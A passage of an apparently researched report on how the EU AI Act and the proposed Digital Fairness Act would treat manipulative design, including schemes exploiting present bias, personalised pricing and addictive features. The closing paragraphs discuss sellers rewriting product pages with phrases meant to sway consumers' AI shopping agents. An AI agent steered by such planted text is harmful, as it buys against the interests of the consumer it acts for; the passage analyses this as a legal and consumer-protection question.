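| Payment that exploits present bias | Banned only in serious cases | Unclear, with some protection for vulnerable consumers |
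| Page written to sway a shopping agent | Probably not covered | Unclear, unless the seller also pays the agent's provider |

The requirement of significant harm makes Article 5 much narrower than the philosophical accounts. A hidden schedule that costs people a few cents would not meet it, but a similar schedule in a gambling app might. Present bias is too common to count as a vulnerability under the article's separate clause on exploiting vulnerabilities. An AI system that targeted people in financial distress with offers of expensive loans would be more likely to fall under that clause.

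According to the EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026), Article 10 of the proposed Act would go further by prohibiting online interfaces that are likely to deceive or manipulate consumers, or otherwise materially distort their economic behaviour. The rule would apply to every trader with an online interface, and its wording does not mention significant harm. Sibony, Esposito and colleagues (2026) call this an outright ban in *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection*. An annex lists practices that would always be illegal, and the Commission could add to the list.

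A hidden schedule might receive milder treatment if its main effect is to keep people using an app. Article 17, which covers addictive features such as autoplay and rewards for using a service many days in a row, largely requires companies to provide an off switch. Domínguez de Olazábal (2026), in *The EU Promises Digital Fairness*, objects that this leaves people to protect themselves from features that companies have deliberately designed and tested. The Commission considered having such features off by default but rejected the idea, partly because it might disrupt business models. It is unclear whether some of these features would break the ban on manipulative design even with an off switch.

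The proposal has only limited rules on offers like the café's. Article 13 would ban personalised prices based on profiling if they are reasonably likely to cause harm and the trader knows with reasonable certainty that the consumer is a minor or vulnerable. A personalised discount might fall under this rule, but the EU Internet Law & Policy Blog points out that traders would not have to collect further data to find out who is vulnerable.

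The definition of vulnerability would include circumstances serious enough to impair a consumer's judgement. Sibony and colleagues welcome the recognition that circumstances, as well as age or disability, can make a person vulnerable. Domínguez de Olazábal argues that exhaustion, loneliness or money problems can affect how anyone responds to commercial pressure. Present bias alone probably wouldn't count as vulnerability, so a café that targeted it would more likely have to worry about the general ban in Article 10.

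Christoph Busch, quoted in Busch and colleagues, says that the proposal closes a gap on shopping agents left by the AI Act and the Digital Services Act. Legal 500's *Digital Fairness Act Targets AI Agents* (2026) explains that Article 26 would let consumers choose whether to confirm every purchase, only certain purchases or none. Even if a consumer chose none, the agent would have to disclose any conflict of interest its provider had, such as being paid for proposing the purchase, and ask for confirmation.

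This would cover a seller that pays the agent's provider for a recommendation, but not one that only rewrites its product page, because the provider then receives no payment and may have no conflict of interest. False claims about the product could still be illegal as misleading practices. If the text is true, a regulator might argue that swaying the agent manipulates the consumer, since Legal 500 says the proposal treats the agent as acting for the consumer. But Article 10 refers to consumers, not to their software. A consumer who confirmed every purchase would see which product the agent had picked, but might not notice the phrase that led to that choice.
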